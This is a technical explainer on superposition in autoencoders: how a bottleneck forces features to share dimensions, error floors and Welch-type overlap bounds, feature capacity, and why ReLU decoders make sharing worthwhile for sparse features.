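# Superposition in compressed autoencoders: why a bottleneck makes features share dimensions, and when nonlinear encoding helps

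## Features, bottlenecks and the three places where nonlinearity can sit

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder turns the input into a hidden vector, and its decoder turns that vector into an estimate of the input. Training adjusts the weights of both to bring the estimate closer to the input. The error is usually measured as squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the input's entries and their estimates, averaged over many inputs. If the hidden vector is as long as the input, the network can just copy the input. A bottleneck is a hidden layer too short for copying, so the encoder has to compress the input.

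Here, the autoencoder compresses a list of features. A feature is a property of the input with a numerical value, such as "mentions a dog". In a toy model, researchers choose the features, and each coordinate of the input is one feature. For real networks, there is no universally accepted definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the third, which they admitted is slightly circular.

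There are n features and m hidden dimensions, with m smaller than n in a bottleneck. On a given input, k features are active, meaning nonzero, and p is the probability that a particular feature is active. A feature is sparse when p is small. For example, a feature for Martin Luther King would be sparse because most words in most texts have nothing to do with him (Elhage and colleagues use this example). Theorems tend to cap k, while experiments tend to fix p. If all features are equally likely to be active, an input has np active features on average. A small p makes inputs with many active features rare, but a cap on k rules them out.

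### A hidden vector as a sum of directions

A linear encoder gives each feature i a vector wᵢ with m entries, its feature direction. When the feature is active, the encoder adds that vector to the hidden layer, scaled by the feature's value xᵢ. The hidden vector is therefore

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ = Wx,

where W is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The features are the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, each between 0 and 1, and the hidden layer has two dimensions. Red gets the direction (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87), so the three directions are 120 degrees apart. A colour with red at 1, green at 0.5 and no blue is encoded as 1·(1, 0) + 0.5·(−0.5, 0.87), or about (0.75, 0.43).

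The simplest way to recover the colours is to take the inner product of h with each colour's direction, that is, to multiply the entries pairwise and add. For pure red, h is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The red reading is right, but the other two should be zero. They are off because the green and blue directions are not perpendicular to red's. This error is called interference, the part of a feature's reading that comes from other active features. Here it is easy to remove because no colour comes in negative amounts. ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, turns the readings into exactly 1, 0, 0.

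The mixed colour does worse, with readings of 0.75, 0 and −0.75. ReLU corrects the blue reading to 0, but red is still too low and green is lost. The information about green is still in h, and a decoder built on the assumption that at most two colours are present can recover the exact amounts, because only one such combination produces (0.75, 0.43). Without that assumption, exact recovery is not always possible. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that a dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) both map to the point (1/3, 0), and no decoder can separate two inputs that share a hidden vector. What can be recovered from a bottleneck therefore depends on the feature directions, the decoder and how many features are active at once.

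### The standard toy model

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, made this scheme into a network whose directions come from training. Its output is

x̂ = ReLU(W′Wx + b),

where W′ is the transpose of W and b is a vector of n adjustable constants, the bias. The compressing encoder is the map from x to Wx, and it is linear. The decoder multiplies by W′, adds b and applies ReLU. The model's only nonlinearity is that final ReLU, so it belongs to the decoder. Because the decoder reuses the encoder's matrix, the model has tied weights. This removes any ambiguity about which direction belongs to a feature: the same vector writes the feature and reads it.

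For a single feature the equation becomes

x̂ᵢ = ReLU( |wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ ),

with the sum running over all the other features. The first term is the signal and the sum is what leaks in from elsewhere. A negative bias helps with leakage that ReLU alone would let through: if overlaps push an inactive feature's reading up to 0.1, a bias of −0.1 brings it back to zero, at the price of lowering true readings by the same amount unless the weights grow to compensate.

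The training data are synthetic. Each feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the other features. The loss is squared reconstruction error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance. Elhage and colleagues also trained the same network without the ReLU. Only the version with the ReLU stored more features than it had dimensions, and only when the features were sparse.

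When features are independent, the leaked sum is pure error, because the other features carry no information about feature i. But in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of autoencoder on records of which words occur together in passages of text, and found that the sum could push an estimate towards the right answer. For example, the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". They call this constructive interference. The toy model excludes it by assuming that features are independent.

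### What counts as superposition

People often describe superposition as "more features than dimensions". Elhage and colleagues' formal test, that the matrix W′W has no inverse, is too loose when applied to all n input features. The matrix has no inverse whenever n exceeds m, the number of dimensions, so a network passes the test even if it gives m features a dimension each and drops the others, with no features sharing a dimension.

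The definition from Prieto and colleagues does better. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

1. The directions overlap: each feature in the set has a nonzero inner product with at least one other.
2. The values are recoverable: some single decoder estimates every feature in the set to a stated accuracy.

They measure accuracy on feature i by Rᵢ², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance. A score of 1 is perfect, and always guessing the average scores 0. The second condition requires a score of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance chosen in advance. Because the score averages error over inputs, a set can qualify even if the decoder fails on rare inputs. With the plain ReLU decoder, the three colours qualify if two colours seldom appear together but fail if they usually do, even though the directions are the same.

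The condition allows any decoder, but Prieto and colleagues distinguish two cases. They call superposition linear if a linear decoder reaches the required accuracy, and nonlinear if only a nonlinear decoder does.

Superposition is also easy to confuse with polysemanticity, where a neuron responds to several unrelated features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a rotation to distinguish the two. If a two-dimensional layer stores two features along its axes, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), makes both neurons polysemantic, because each now responds to both features. But the inner product of the two directions is still zero, so the features don't interfere, and reversing the rotation restores the original code. Rotating a layer can change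 whether its neurons are polysemantic, but not how much its features overlap, because it preserves every inner product. A polysemantic neuron is therefore a reason to suspect superposition, but far from proof of it.

### Three meanings of "nonlinear encoding"

"Nonlinear encoding" can refer to a nonlinear map into the bottleneck, a nonlinear decoder after it, or the encoder of a separate network trained later on the hidden vectors. A result about one of these may not hold for the others.

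With a nonlinear map into the bottleneck, h is no longer a weighted sum of fixed directions. A network could, for instance, store one number in the leading digits of a coordinate and another in the trailing digits. Elhage and colleagues doubted that trained networks do much of this. Most of a network's computation is linear, so it would have to unpack the numbers before using them, and the sharp steps such a code needs are probably hard to learn. This was an intuition, and they listed the question as open. The toy model cannot answer it because its encoder is linear. Evidence has to come from theory about what such codes could gain and from networks that can learn nonlinear codes. For example, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024), the smallest networks marked a symbol's position in a sequence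 by the scale of its vector instead of giving each position its own directions.

Whether an encoder is linear depends on which features one chooses. For example, "mentions a dog" is a highly nonlinear function of the raw text, and a network may need many layers to compute it. But if the network then adds the result to the hidden vector along a single direction, the encoder is linear in that feature. Elhage and colleagues add that one can redescribe even an exotic code as linear by choosing more exotic features, such as "the leading digit of x". Anyone who claims that a network encodes nonlinearly should therefore list the features they have in mind.

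A nonlinear decoder changes how the compressed vector h is read but not how it is produced. ReLU is a mild nonlinearity. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse vector from fewer linear measurements than it has entries, allows much stronger ones. A typical method considers every x that would have produced the observed h and picks the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute value. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates the encoder from the decoder by splitting the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that language models store features linearly, into two claims. Linear representation means that h = Wx, which restricts the encoder. Linear accessibility means that each feature has a fixed probe vector whose inner product with h gives the feature's value to within a tolerance, which restricts the decoder. Garg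 and colleagues proved that these claims are not equivalent, although writers had often treated them as such, because reading every feature linearly can require a considerably wider layer than reading them nonlinearly. Their theorems and the toy model's comparisons of ReLU with no ReLU both concern the decoder.

The remaining meaning involves a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a separate network, wider than the layer it studies, which researchers train on the hidden vectors of a finished model to write each vector as a sum of a few learned directions. Its encoder computes something like ReLU(Vh + c), where V is a matrix and c is the encoder's own bias. This encoder has the same form as the toy model's decoder and does the same job, which is to estimate feature values from a vector that has already been compressed. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*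 (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) even reverses the terms, using "decoding" for the step from sparse features to the hidden vector, which is the encoding step in the toy model.

They ask whether one pass through an SAE encoder reads features as well as a search for the best sparse code for each input. The accuracy lost by using the single pass is the amortisation gap, and they prove that it is never zero under their assumptions. If a more elaborate SAE encoder recovers features better, that is evidence about reading features, but it gives no reason to think that the model under study would have gained by compressing them nonlinearly.

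### Where the idea came from

Sparse coding began in the study of vision. In the 1990s, Olshausen and Field proposed that natural images can be described as sums of a few patterns drawn from a large stock, and asked whether the visual cortex does this. Word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, brought directions into the study of language. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". Faruqui and colleagues then applied sparse coding to word embeddings. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), Arora, Li and colleagues used it to separate the meanings of ambiguous words. They argued that the vector for "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the garment, the drawn match and the physical act, and described the senses as lying in "linear superposition". They recovered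 such senses using about 2,000 directions shared across the vocabulary. The mathematics of compressed sensing had also matured from about 2006 onward. By 2020, researchers studying image classifiers had suggested superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons, and the 2022 toy model gave them a network in which they could check this directly.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

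A proof covers every case that meets its conditions, including codes that nobody has thought of. For example, Ivanitskiy and colleagues restrict features to the values 0 and 1 and prove that, for suitable matrices W and a suitable bias, ReLU(W′Wx + b) is nonzero on exactly the active features. Such a theorem does not establish whether training would produce a suitable W, or whether the features of real data meet the conditions.

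Toy experiments address the first of these. Because the researchers made the features, they can compare the learned directions with the known features. Elhage and colleagues stress this advantage, calling superposition the "ground truth" in their model, whereas in other networks it may be only a convenient description after the fact. But they also chose the features' sparsity, importance and independence, and they say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks. They expected superposition itself to carry over, but were much less sure about the particular geometric arrangements they found.

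A trained language model comes with no list of its features, so researchers have to estimate the feature directions before they can test them. Shi and colleagues grade the resulting claims on a six-level scale. The lowest level is the claim that h carries some information about a feature. Higher levels include claims to have found the feature's actual direction and claims to have changed the model's behaviour by intervening on it. The highest level is an account that correctly predicts behaviour on cases it was not fitted to. A probe that reads "mentions a dog" from a layer supports a claim near the bottom of the scale, since the model may not use that information. A failed linear probe supports even less, because the feature may be stored in a way that only a nonlinear decoder can read.

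## What linear algebra forces when features outnumber dimensions

An m-dimensional layer can hold at most m nonzero directions that are all perpendicular to one another. With more than m features, an encoder has to drop some by giving them the zero vector, let some directions overlap, or do both. Having more features than dimensions does not determine which of these happens, and it does not imply that every feature overlaps with another. With four features in three dimensions, for example, two features could each have their own dimension while the other two share the third.

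Putting a price on either choice requires a decoder. For a linear decoder, the price can be worked out exactly.

### The error floor

We remove the ReLU from the toy model and give the decoder its own matrix D, with n rows and m columns, so the output is DWx plus a bias. The bias only accounts for the mean. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) derives the older result that a linear autoencoder with biases is equivalent to one without biases trained on mean-centered data. We therefore assume that every feature has mean zero. For now, we also assume that the features are uncorrelated and that each has variance 1.

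Let M = DW. Perfect reconstruction would require M to be the n × n identity matrix, which has rank n. But the input is compressed to m numbers, so M has rank at most m. M therefore sends at least n − m perpendicular input directions to zero. The input has variance 1 along each of these directions, and all of that variance is lost, so the squared reconstruction error is at least n − m. A network that keeps m features and drops the others has exactly this error.

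Sparsity does not reduce the share of the variance lost. In the toy data of Elhage and colleagues, each feature has variance p/3 − p²/4, so the floor is n − m times that amount, and the share lost is (n − m)/n for every p. The floor falls as features become rarer, but only because there is less variance to reconstruct.

A nonlinear compressing encoder cannot reduce squared error either, as long as the decoder stays linear. The output Dh lies in a subspace of at most m dimensions, regardless of how h was produced. The closest point to x in that subspace is the perpendicular projection of x, which a linear encoder can already compute.

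### Unequal features and principal components

If some features vary more than others, a linear autoencoder should keep the ones that vary most. Principal component analysis (PCA) generalizes this. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most variance left, and so on. By a theorem Eckart and Young published in 1936, the best linear autoencoder projects the data onto the first m of these directions, and its error is the variance along the remaining directions.

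When features are uncorrelated and have different variances, the principal directions are the features themselves. With variances of 4, 2 and 1 and two hidden dimensions, the best network keeps the first two features and has an error of 1. Importance weights have the same effect because they multiply the variances. Elhage and colleagues trained a linear model with 20 features and five dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The trained model kept the five most important features, each in its own dimension, and dropped the other fifteen.

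Tying the weights does not increase the minimum reconstruction error here. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) proves the PCA result for one hidden dimension and any input distribution, and notes that the optimal map is a symmetric projection, which a tied network can produce.

Untied weights make measured overlap hard to interpret. Kunin and colleagues emphasise that an ordinary linear autoencoder learns the principal subspace but not the principal directions. For any invertible m × m matrix G, replacing W by GW and D by DG⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, but it can change the inner products between feature directions almost arbitrarily. For example, two features stored at (1, 0) and (0, 1) could move to (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), and the decoder would compensate exactly. Overlap in such a network may therefore depend only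 on which of many equivalent solutions training happened to find.

A penalty on the squared weights removes most of this freedom. Kunin and colleagues prove that, with this penalty, the encoder and decoder are transposes of each other wherever the gradient is zero. The remaining freedom is to rotate or reflect the hidden layer, which leaves every overlap unchanged.

### When features are equal, sharing ties with dropping

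The case of equal features is more delicate, because PCA has no reason to prefer one direction to another. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, give a short calculation for tied weights that makes the tie visible. Let A = W′W. For uncorrelated features with variance 1, the error is

n − tr(2A − A²),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and also the sum of its eigenvalues. An eigenvalue λ of A contributes 2λ − λ² to the trace, which equals 1 − (1 − λ)² and so is never more than 1. At most m eigenvalues are nonzero. The trace is therefore at most m, which gives the floor of n − m again.

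The calculation also shows exactly which codes reach the floor. A must have m eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, which makes it the perpendicular projection onto some m-dimensional subspace. Any such subspace reaches the floor, whether or not it lines up with the features.

Consider a linear network that stores two features in one dimension. The weights (1, 0) keep the first feature and drop the second, giving errors of 0 and 1. The weights (0.71, −0.71) store both features in opposite directions. The network estimates the first feature as half the difference between the two, and the second as the negative of that, so each estimate has an error of 0.5. The total error is 1 in both cases, so sharing the dimension splits the loss between the features without reducing it.

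Elhage and colleagues say in a footnote that superposition is never optimal in a linear model. This is too strong if superposition just means overlap. Their formula for the linear loss adds (1 − |wᵢ|²)² for each feature and (wᵢ·wⱼ)² for each ordered pair. With equal importances, it gives 1 for both of the codes above, so a linear model can share dimensions between equally important features, though it gains nothing by doing so. The statement is right when importances differ, as they did in the 20-feature experiment, because representing only the m most important features then gives the lowest loss.

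In practice, the starting weights determine which of the equally good subspaces the network learns. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky, 2026) analyzes training in large tied linear autoencoders on equal, uncorrelated inputs. When there are far more training examples than input dimensions, each nonzero eigenvalue of A follows an S-shaped curve to 1, while the zero eigenvalues stay at zero and the eigenvectors do not change. The trained network therefore projects onto the subspace spanned by its random initial weights, which almost never aligns with the features. So overlapping directions in a trained network are not, on their own, evidence that overlap lowered the loss.

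Training does not always reach the error floor. Golikov and colleagues find that a tied network with a very narrow hidden layer can get stuck at a worse solution if its initial weights are large and it has fewer training examples than input dimensions.

### How much full-length directions must overlap

The shared code above used short vectors, with each weight 0.71 rather than 1. If every feature instead gets a direction of length 1, a tied linear decoder recovers a lone active feature at its full value, but overlap becomes unavoidable. The minimum overlap can be derived in three steps.

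1. The diagonal entries of W′W are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n.
2. At most m eigenvalues are nonzero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of their squares is smallest when all m are equal, at n/m each. The sum of squares is therefore at least n²/m.
3. The sum of squared eigenvalues is also the sum of the squared entries of W′W. The diagonal contributes n to this sum, and the squared overlaps contribute the rest.

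Subtracting the diagonal gives

Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ n(n − m)/m,

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features, so each pair counts twice. Datta, Howard and Cochran (2009), in *Geometry of the Welch Bounds*, use essentially this argument. Equality holds when WW′ is n/m times the identity matrix. Mathematicians call such a set of directions a tight frame. Loosely, it covers the hidden space evenly, with no direction favoured over another.

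A bound on the worst pair follows by averaging. There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, and the largest squared overlap is at least as big as the average one, so

max |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √( (n − m) / (m(n − 1)) ).

This is the Welch bound, from a 1974 theorem by Welch. *Continuous Welch bounds with Applications* (2021) states the full theorem, which also gives lower bounds for sums of higher powers of the overlaps. The worst pair's overlap equals the bound only if the directions form a tight frame and every pair overlaps by the same amount, up to sign. The three colour directions from the previous section meet these conditions. Each pair has an inner product of −0.5, and the bound for n = 3 and m = 2 is 0.5.

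With 10,000 features in 100 dimensions, the Welch bound is just under 0.1, but small pairwise overlaps are not enough to make a linear reading accurate when there are thousands of them. On average, a feature's squared overlaps with all the others sum to at least 99. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a tied linear reading therefore contains, on average, at least 99 times as much variance from interference as from the feature itself.

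### The pentagon, worked through

Five features in two dimensions show how these results fit together. Place five unit vectors at the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Each vector has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with an inner product of 0.309, and two at 144 degrees, with an inner product of −0.809. The squared overlaps for one feature are

2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809² = 1.5,

so the total for all five is 7.5. This is the minimum, since n(n − m)/m = 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. The pentagon is a tight frame.

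For five directions in the plane, the Welch bound is 0.612, but the worst pair always overlaps by at least 0.809. This is because any five lines through a point in the plane include two that are at most 36 degrees apart, and the cosine of 36 degrees is 0.809. Evenly spaced lines achieve this minimum. The Welch bound holds for every n and m, but for some values no set of directions attains it.

Suppose the features are uncorrelated with variance 1 and are read with a tied linear decoder. Each feature's own contribution has the right size, so the error comes only from leakage and totals 7.5. A network that stores nothing and always outputs the average does better, with an error of 5. The best linear decoder has an error of 3, which equals the lower bound n − m.

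Shi and colleagues prove that the ratio between these two errors, here 7.5/3 = 2.5, is n/m for any tight frame of unit vectors. The extra error comes from requiring unit length rather than from tying the weights. For a tight frame, the best linear decoder multiplies the tied readings by m/n, which is 0.4 for the pentagon. A tied network can achieve the same result by shortening every direction to √0.4, or about 0.63.

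| Code for five features in two dimensions | Total squared overlap | Error with tied linear decoder | Error with best linear decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep two features, drop three | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Pentagon, directions of length 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Pentagon, directions of length 0.63 | 1.2 | 3 | 3 |

The shortened pentagon reads a lone feature of value 1 as only 0.4, because full-strength readings let in too much interference. A linear decoder cannot have both full-strength readings and the lowest possible error, even when its weights are separate from the encoder's. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) proves a Welch-type bound for such untied weights, assuming only that M has rank at most m and that each feature is read at full strength (the diagonal entries of M are 1). The squared leakage is again at least n(n − m)/m, because a matrix of rank m or less has a trace of at most √m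 times the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

### Feature capacity

The total overlap describes a whole code. To describe how much room a single feature gets, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes j = i. A dropped feature has a capacity of 0 by convention. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and overlap brings the number down. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name "dimensionality", and one can think of it as the fraction of a dimension that the feature occupies.

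For unit vectors, the capacity is 1 divided by 1 plus the feature's squared overlaps:

- In an antipodal pair, where two features point in opposite directions along one dimension, each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.
- In a triangle, each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3.
- In a pentagon, each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5.

The capacities add up to 1 for the pair and to 2 for the triangle and the pentagon, which is the number of dimensions in each case. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the sum cannot exceed m. Cᵢ is the squared cosine of the angle between column i of W′W and the coordinate axis of feature i. All the columns lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions. The squared cosine between an axis and any vector in this subspace is at most the squared length of the projection of the axis's unit vector onto the subspace. Over all n axes, those squared lengths add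 up to the dimension of the subspace, which is at most m.

Total capacity is therefore at most m, but the proof doesn't determine how it is divided among the features. Five features in two dimensions could have capacities of 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, or 2/5 each, or 1, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0. Scherlis and colleagues prove that for any list of numbers between 0 and 1 that adds up to m, some encoder has those capacities. They also prove that an encoder's capacities add up to m only if its features split into mutually perpendicular groups, each forming a tight frame in its own subspace. The best division depends on the loss and the data.

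A layer can also waste capacity. If two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), each has a capacity of 2/3, for a total of 4/3 in a two-dimensional layer. An untied linear decoder can still recover both features perfectly, because the two directions are linearly independent. Their capacities are below 1 because the definition assumes a tied decoder. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, Cᵢ is the squared correlation between a feature and its tied linear reading.

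Scherlis and colleagues offer a second definition, which first stretches the hidden space so that the directions cover it evenly. Under this definition, both features in the example have a capacity of 1, and the total always equals the rank of W. They suspected that it corresponds to using the best linear decoder but had not checked the math. The correspondence holds. With uncorrelated features of variance 1, the best linear decoder makes M a projection, and the error on feature i is 1 minus the i-th diagonal entry of M. That entry is therefore both the feature's Rᵢ² and its capacity under the second definition.

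A linear decoder strictly limits superposition. For uncorrelated features, the values of Rᵢ² add up to at most m, the number of dimensions, so at most m/(1 − ε) features can have an Rᵢ² of at least 1 − ε. For example, a layer with 100 dimensions can hold at most 105 such features with an Rᵢ² of at least 0.95.

### Correlated features and nonlinear decoders

The limit of 105 depends on the features being uncorrelated. Suppose two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the hidden layer has one dimension. The first principal direction is their sum, and a network that stores it can estimate each feature as the average of the two. The total error is then 0.1, compared with 1 if the features were uncorrelated. Both features have an Rᵢ² of 0.95, so they are in linear superposition at a tolerance of 0.05. In general, the minimum total error is the sum of the n − m smallest eigenvalues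 of the features' covariance matrix, which is zero if the features vary only within an m-dimensional subspace.

Nonlinear decoding is the larger gap in the linear analysis. The bounds on overlap still hold, because they depend only on the feature directions, but they no longer determine the error. For example, the triangle of colours has a total squared overlap of 1.5, but ReLU removes all the interference whenever only one colour is present.

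A linear autoencoder cannot exploit sparsity because its squared error depends only on the data's means and covariances. Its error is the same for sparse features as for dense, normally distributed ones with the same means and variances. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* gives an extreme example, in which a linear autoencoder does not detect a hidden direction in the data at all.

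Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner show how a nonlinear decoder can avoid the rank limit. They replace ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, and use features that are symmetric around zero. The cube of wᵢ·h equals the inner product of two vectors with m³ entries each, one containing all the triple products of entries of wᵢ and the other those of h. The decoder therefore acts like a linear one reading from m³ dimensions. If n is greater than m³ and p is below roughly 1/m³, the best code with a cubic decoder reduces the error, compared with outputting zero, by an amount proportional to pm³. With a linear decoder, or with directions that do not overlap, the reduction is proportional to pm.

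## When sharing a dimension lowers the error

With a linear decoder, making two equally important features share a dimension gives exactly the same error as keeping one and dropping the other. With a ReLU in the decoder, sharing gives a lower error if the features are sparse. An example with two features and one hidden dimension shows why.

### Two features in one dimension

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, and each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Give them the weights +1 and −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The decoder estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This is the toy model with tied weights and no bias, and Shi and colleagues use it as their worked example. Only four inputs are possible:

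| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability | h | Decoder's output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1 − p)² | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | p(1 − p) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | p(1 − p) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | p² | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

The decoder fails only when both features are active. They then cancel, and it reads both as absent. The total error is therefore 2p².

A network that uses the whole dimension for the first feature and always outputs zero for the second has an error of 1 whenever the second is active, so its average error is p. Sharing has a lower error when 2p² is less than p, or when p is below 1/2. At p = 0.05, both features are active on one input in 400, and sharing has an average error of 0.005, compared with 0.05 for keeping one feature.

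A linear decoder applied to the same h does much worse. Each feature contributes half of the variance of h, so the squared correlation between either feature and h is 1/2. The best linear decoder therefore explains half of each feature's variance for any p. With the ReLU decoder, each feature has an Rᵢ² of 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.947 at p = 0.05 and approaches 1 as p shrinks. The two features are therefore in nonlinear superposition.

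Sparsity doesn't help the linear decoder because even a single active feature causes an error. At p = 0.05, if only the first feature is active, the best linear estimates are 0.55 for the first feature and −0.45 for the second. These errors become rarer as p falls, but so does the signal. The ReLU decoder makes errors only when both features are active, which is much rarer.

### Giving both networks a bias

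Guessing a dropped feature's mean, p, instead of zero reduces the error from p to the feature's variance, p(1 − p). Sharing then gives a lower error only if 2p² is less than p(1 − p), so the break-even point moves from p = 1/2 to p = 1/3. At p = 0.05 this makes little difference, since the error of the network that keeps one feature falls only from 0.05 to 0.0475.

But a constant guess is a bias, and the sharing network can use one too. Let both features have a bias of b and shorten the weights to ±√(1 − b). A lone active feature still reads as exactly 1, and both features read as b when h is 0. The best b is the probability that both features are active given that h is 0, and the total error becomes

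2p²(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

This is less than p(1 − p) for every p below 1/2 and equal to it at p = 1/2. The break-even point of 1/3 therefore comes from giving one network a bias but not the other.

Shi and colleagues define the superposition benefit of a code as the lowest error of any code of the same width without overlaps, minus the lowest error of the code itself, where both codes get the best decoder from a chosen class. They distinguish this benefit from the gap between two particular networks. If any decoder is allowed, the benefit here is about 0.0425 at p = 0.05. The ReLU with a bias achieves it because it outputs the average value of each feature given h, which gives the lowest squared error of any decoder.

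With weights of 1 and 2, the four inputs would have four different hidden values, and a lookup table could recover both features perfectly. A ReLU decoder of the toy model's form can't do this. The error above is therefore specific to the code and decoder, since one number can encode both features.

### A gain of order p and a cost of order p²

The same comparison works in larger networks. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) starts with a network that gives each of m features its own dimension, reconstructs them exactly, and outputs the mean of each remaining feature. The paper then adds one more feature, pointing in the opposite direction to one already stored.

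Active features in their model have random strengths, with mean v and variance s². Storing the extra feature removes the error from guessing its mean, so the gain is the feature's variance:

p(v² + s²) − p²v².

Sharing a dimension adds error only when the two opposite features are active together. The ReLU then outputs the difference between their strengths for the stronger feature and zero for the weaker one, so both outputs are too low by the weaker feature's strength. The average squared error is the probability that both features are active, times twice the average square of the weaker feature's strength in those cases. If the features are independent and each is active with probability p, the probability that both are active is p².

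As p falls, the error removed by storing the extra feature shrinks in proportion to p, while the error added by sharing a dimension shrinks in proportion to p², so storing the feature must eventually remove more error than it adds. Guo and colleagues mostly use strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2, and one of their settings has 10,000 features with 50 active on average, so p = 0.005. Storing the extra feature then removes about 0.0066 of error and adds about 0.000033, which is roughly 200 times smaller. For these strengths, storing the feature lowers the total error for any p below 4/7.

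So when features are independent and sufficiently sparse, a network with a ReLU decoder is never optimal if none of its features share a dimension. This result doesn't establish which network is best, or at what width a trained network represents every feature, which Guo and colleagues study separately.

Elhage and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by sorting the loss according to how many features are active. For very sparse data, inputs with one active feature dominate. If feature i is active alone with value 1, it adds an error of

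ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)²

to each inactive feature j. This is zero if the overlap is negative and the bias is not positive. Without the ReLU or the bias, the error is (wᵢ·wⱼ)², which has the same order in p as the benefit of representing the feature. The ReLU changes the comparison by removing negative interference from inputs with one active feature.

We can add opposite features until every dimension holds a pair, for a total of 2m features. Each feature interferes only with its partner, so the interference error per pair stays of order p² as pairs are added. The limit is 2m because at most 2m nonzero vectors in m dimensions can have pairwise inner products that are all zero or negative. With more features, some overlaps are positive, and a ReLU without a bias doesn't remove the resulting interference.

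A negative bias can remove positive overlaps too. If all the directions have length 1 and the largest overlap between any two is μ < 1, we can multiply each reading by 1/(1 − μ) and subtract μ/(1 − μ). A lone feature of value 1 still reads as 1, and every other reading is zero or negative, so the ReLU removes it. For 0/1 features, errors again occur only when at least two features are active, although the multiplier makes those errors larger. For the pentagon, where μ is 0.309, the multiplier is 1.45 and the bias is −0.45.

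Features with graded strengths can't get this benefit without some added error. In the pentagon, a lone feature of strength 0.2 would have a reading of 0.29 − 0.45 = −0.16, which the ReLU would set to zero. This happens with only one active feature, so it adds error of order p, and sharing lowers the total error only if the gain is larger. Ivanitskiy and colleagues restrict their features to 0 and 1 partly to exclude small nonzero values, which would make it infeasible to identify exactly which features are active.

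### How importance divides the dimensions

The examples so far treat features as equally important. When importances differ, the network also has to decide how much of a dimension each feature deserves. Scherlis and colleagues solved this problem exactly for a network with a different task. The hidden layer is still Wx, but the output is a single number, the squared length of Wx plus a bias. The target is

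v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + … + vₙxₙ²,

where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network therefore computes something from the features instead of reconstructing them. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

The expected loss, with the best bias, is

(κ − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)².

Here κ is the kurtosis, the average of xᵢ⁴ for a feature with mean 0 and variance 1. It is high when most of the variance comes from rare, large values, and it is 3 for a normal distribution. The first sum penalizes giving a feature the wrong weight in the output. The second penalizes overlaps, which add products of different features that the target doesn't contain. A higher kurtosis increases the penalty for wrong weights but doesn't change the penalty for overlaps.

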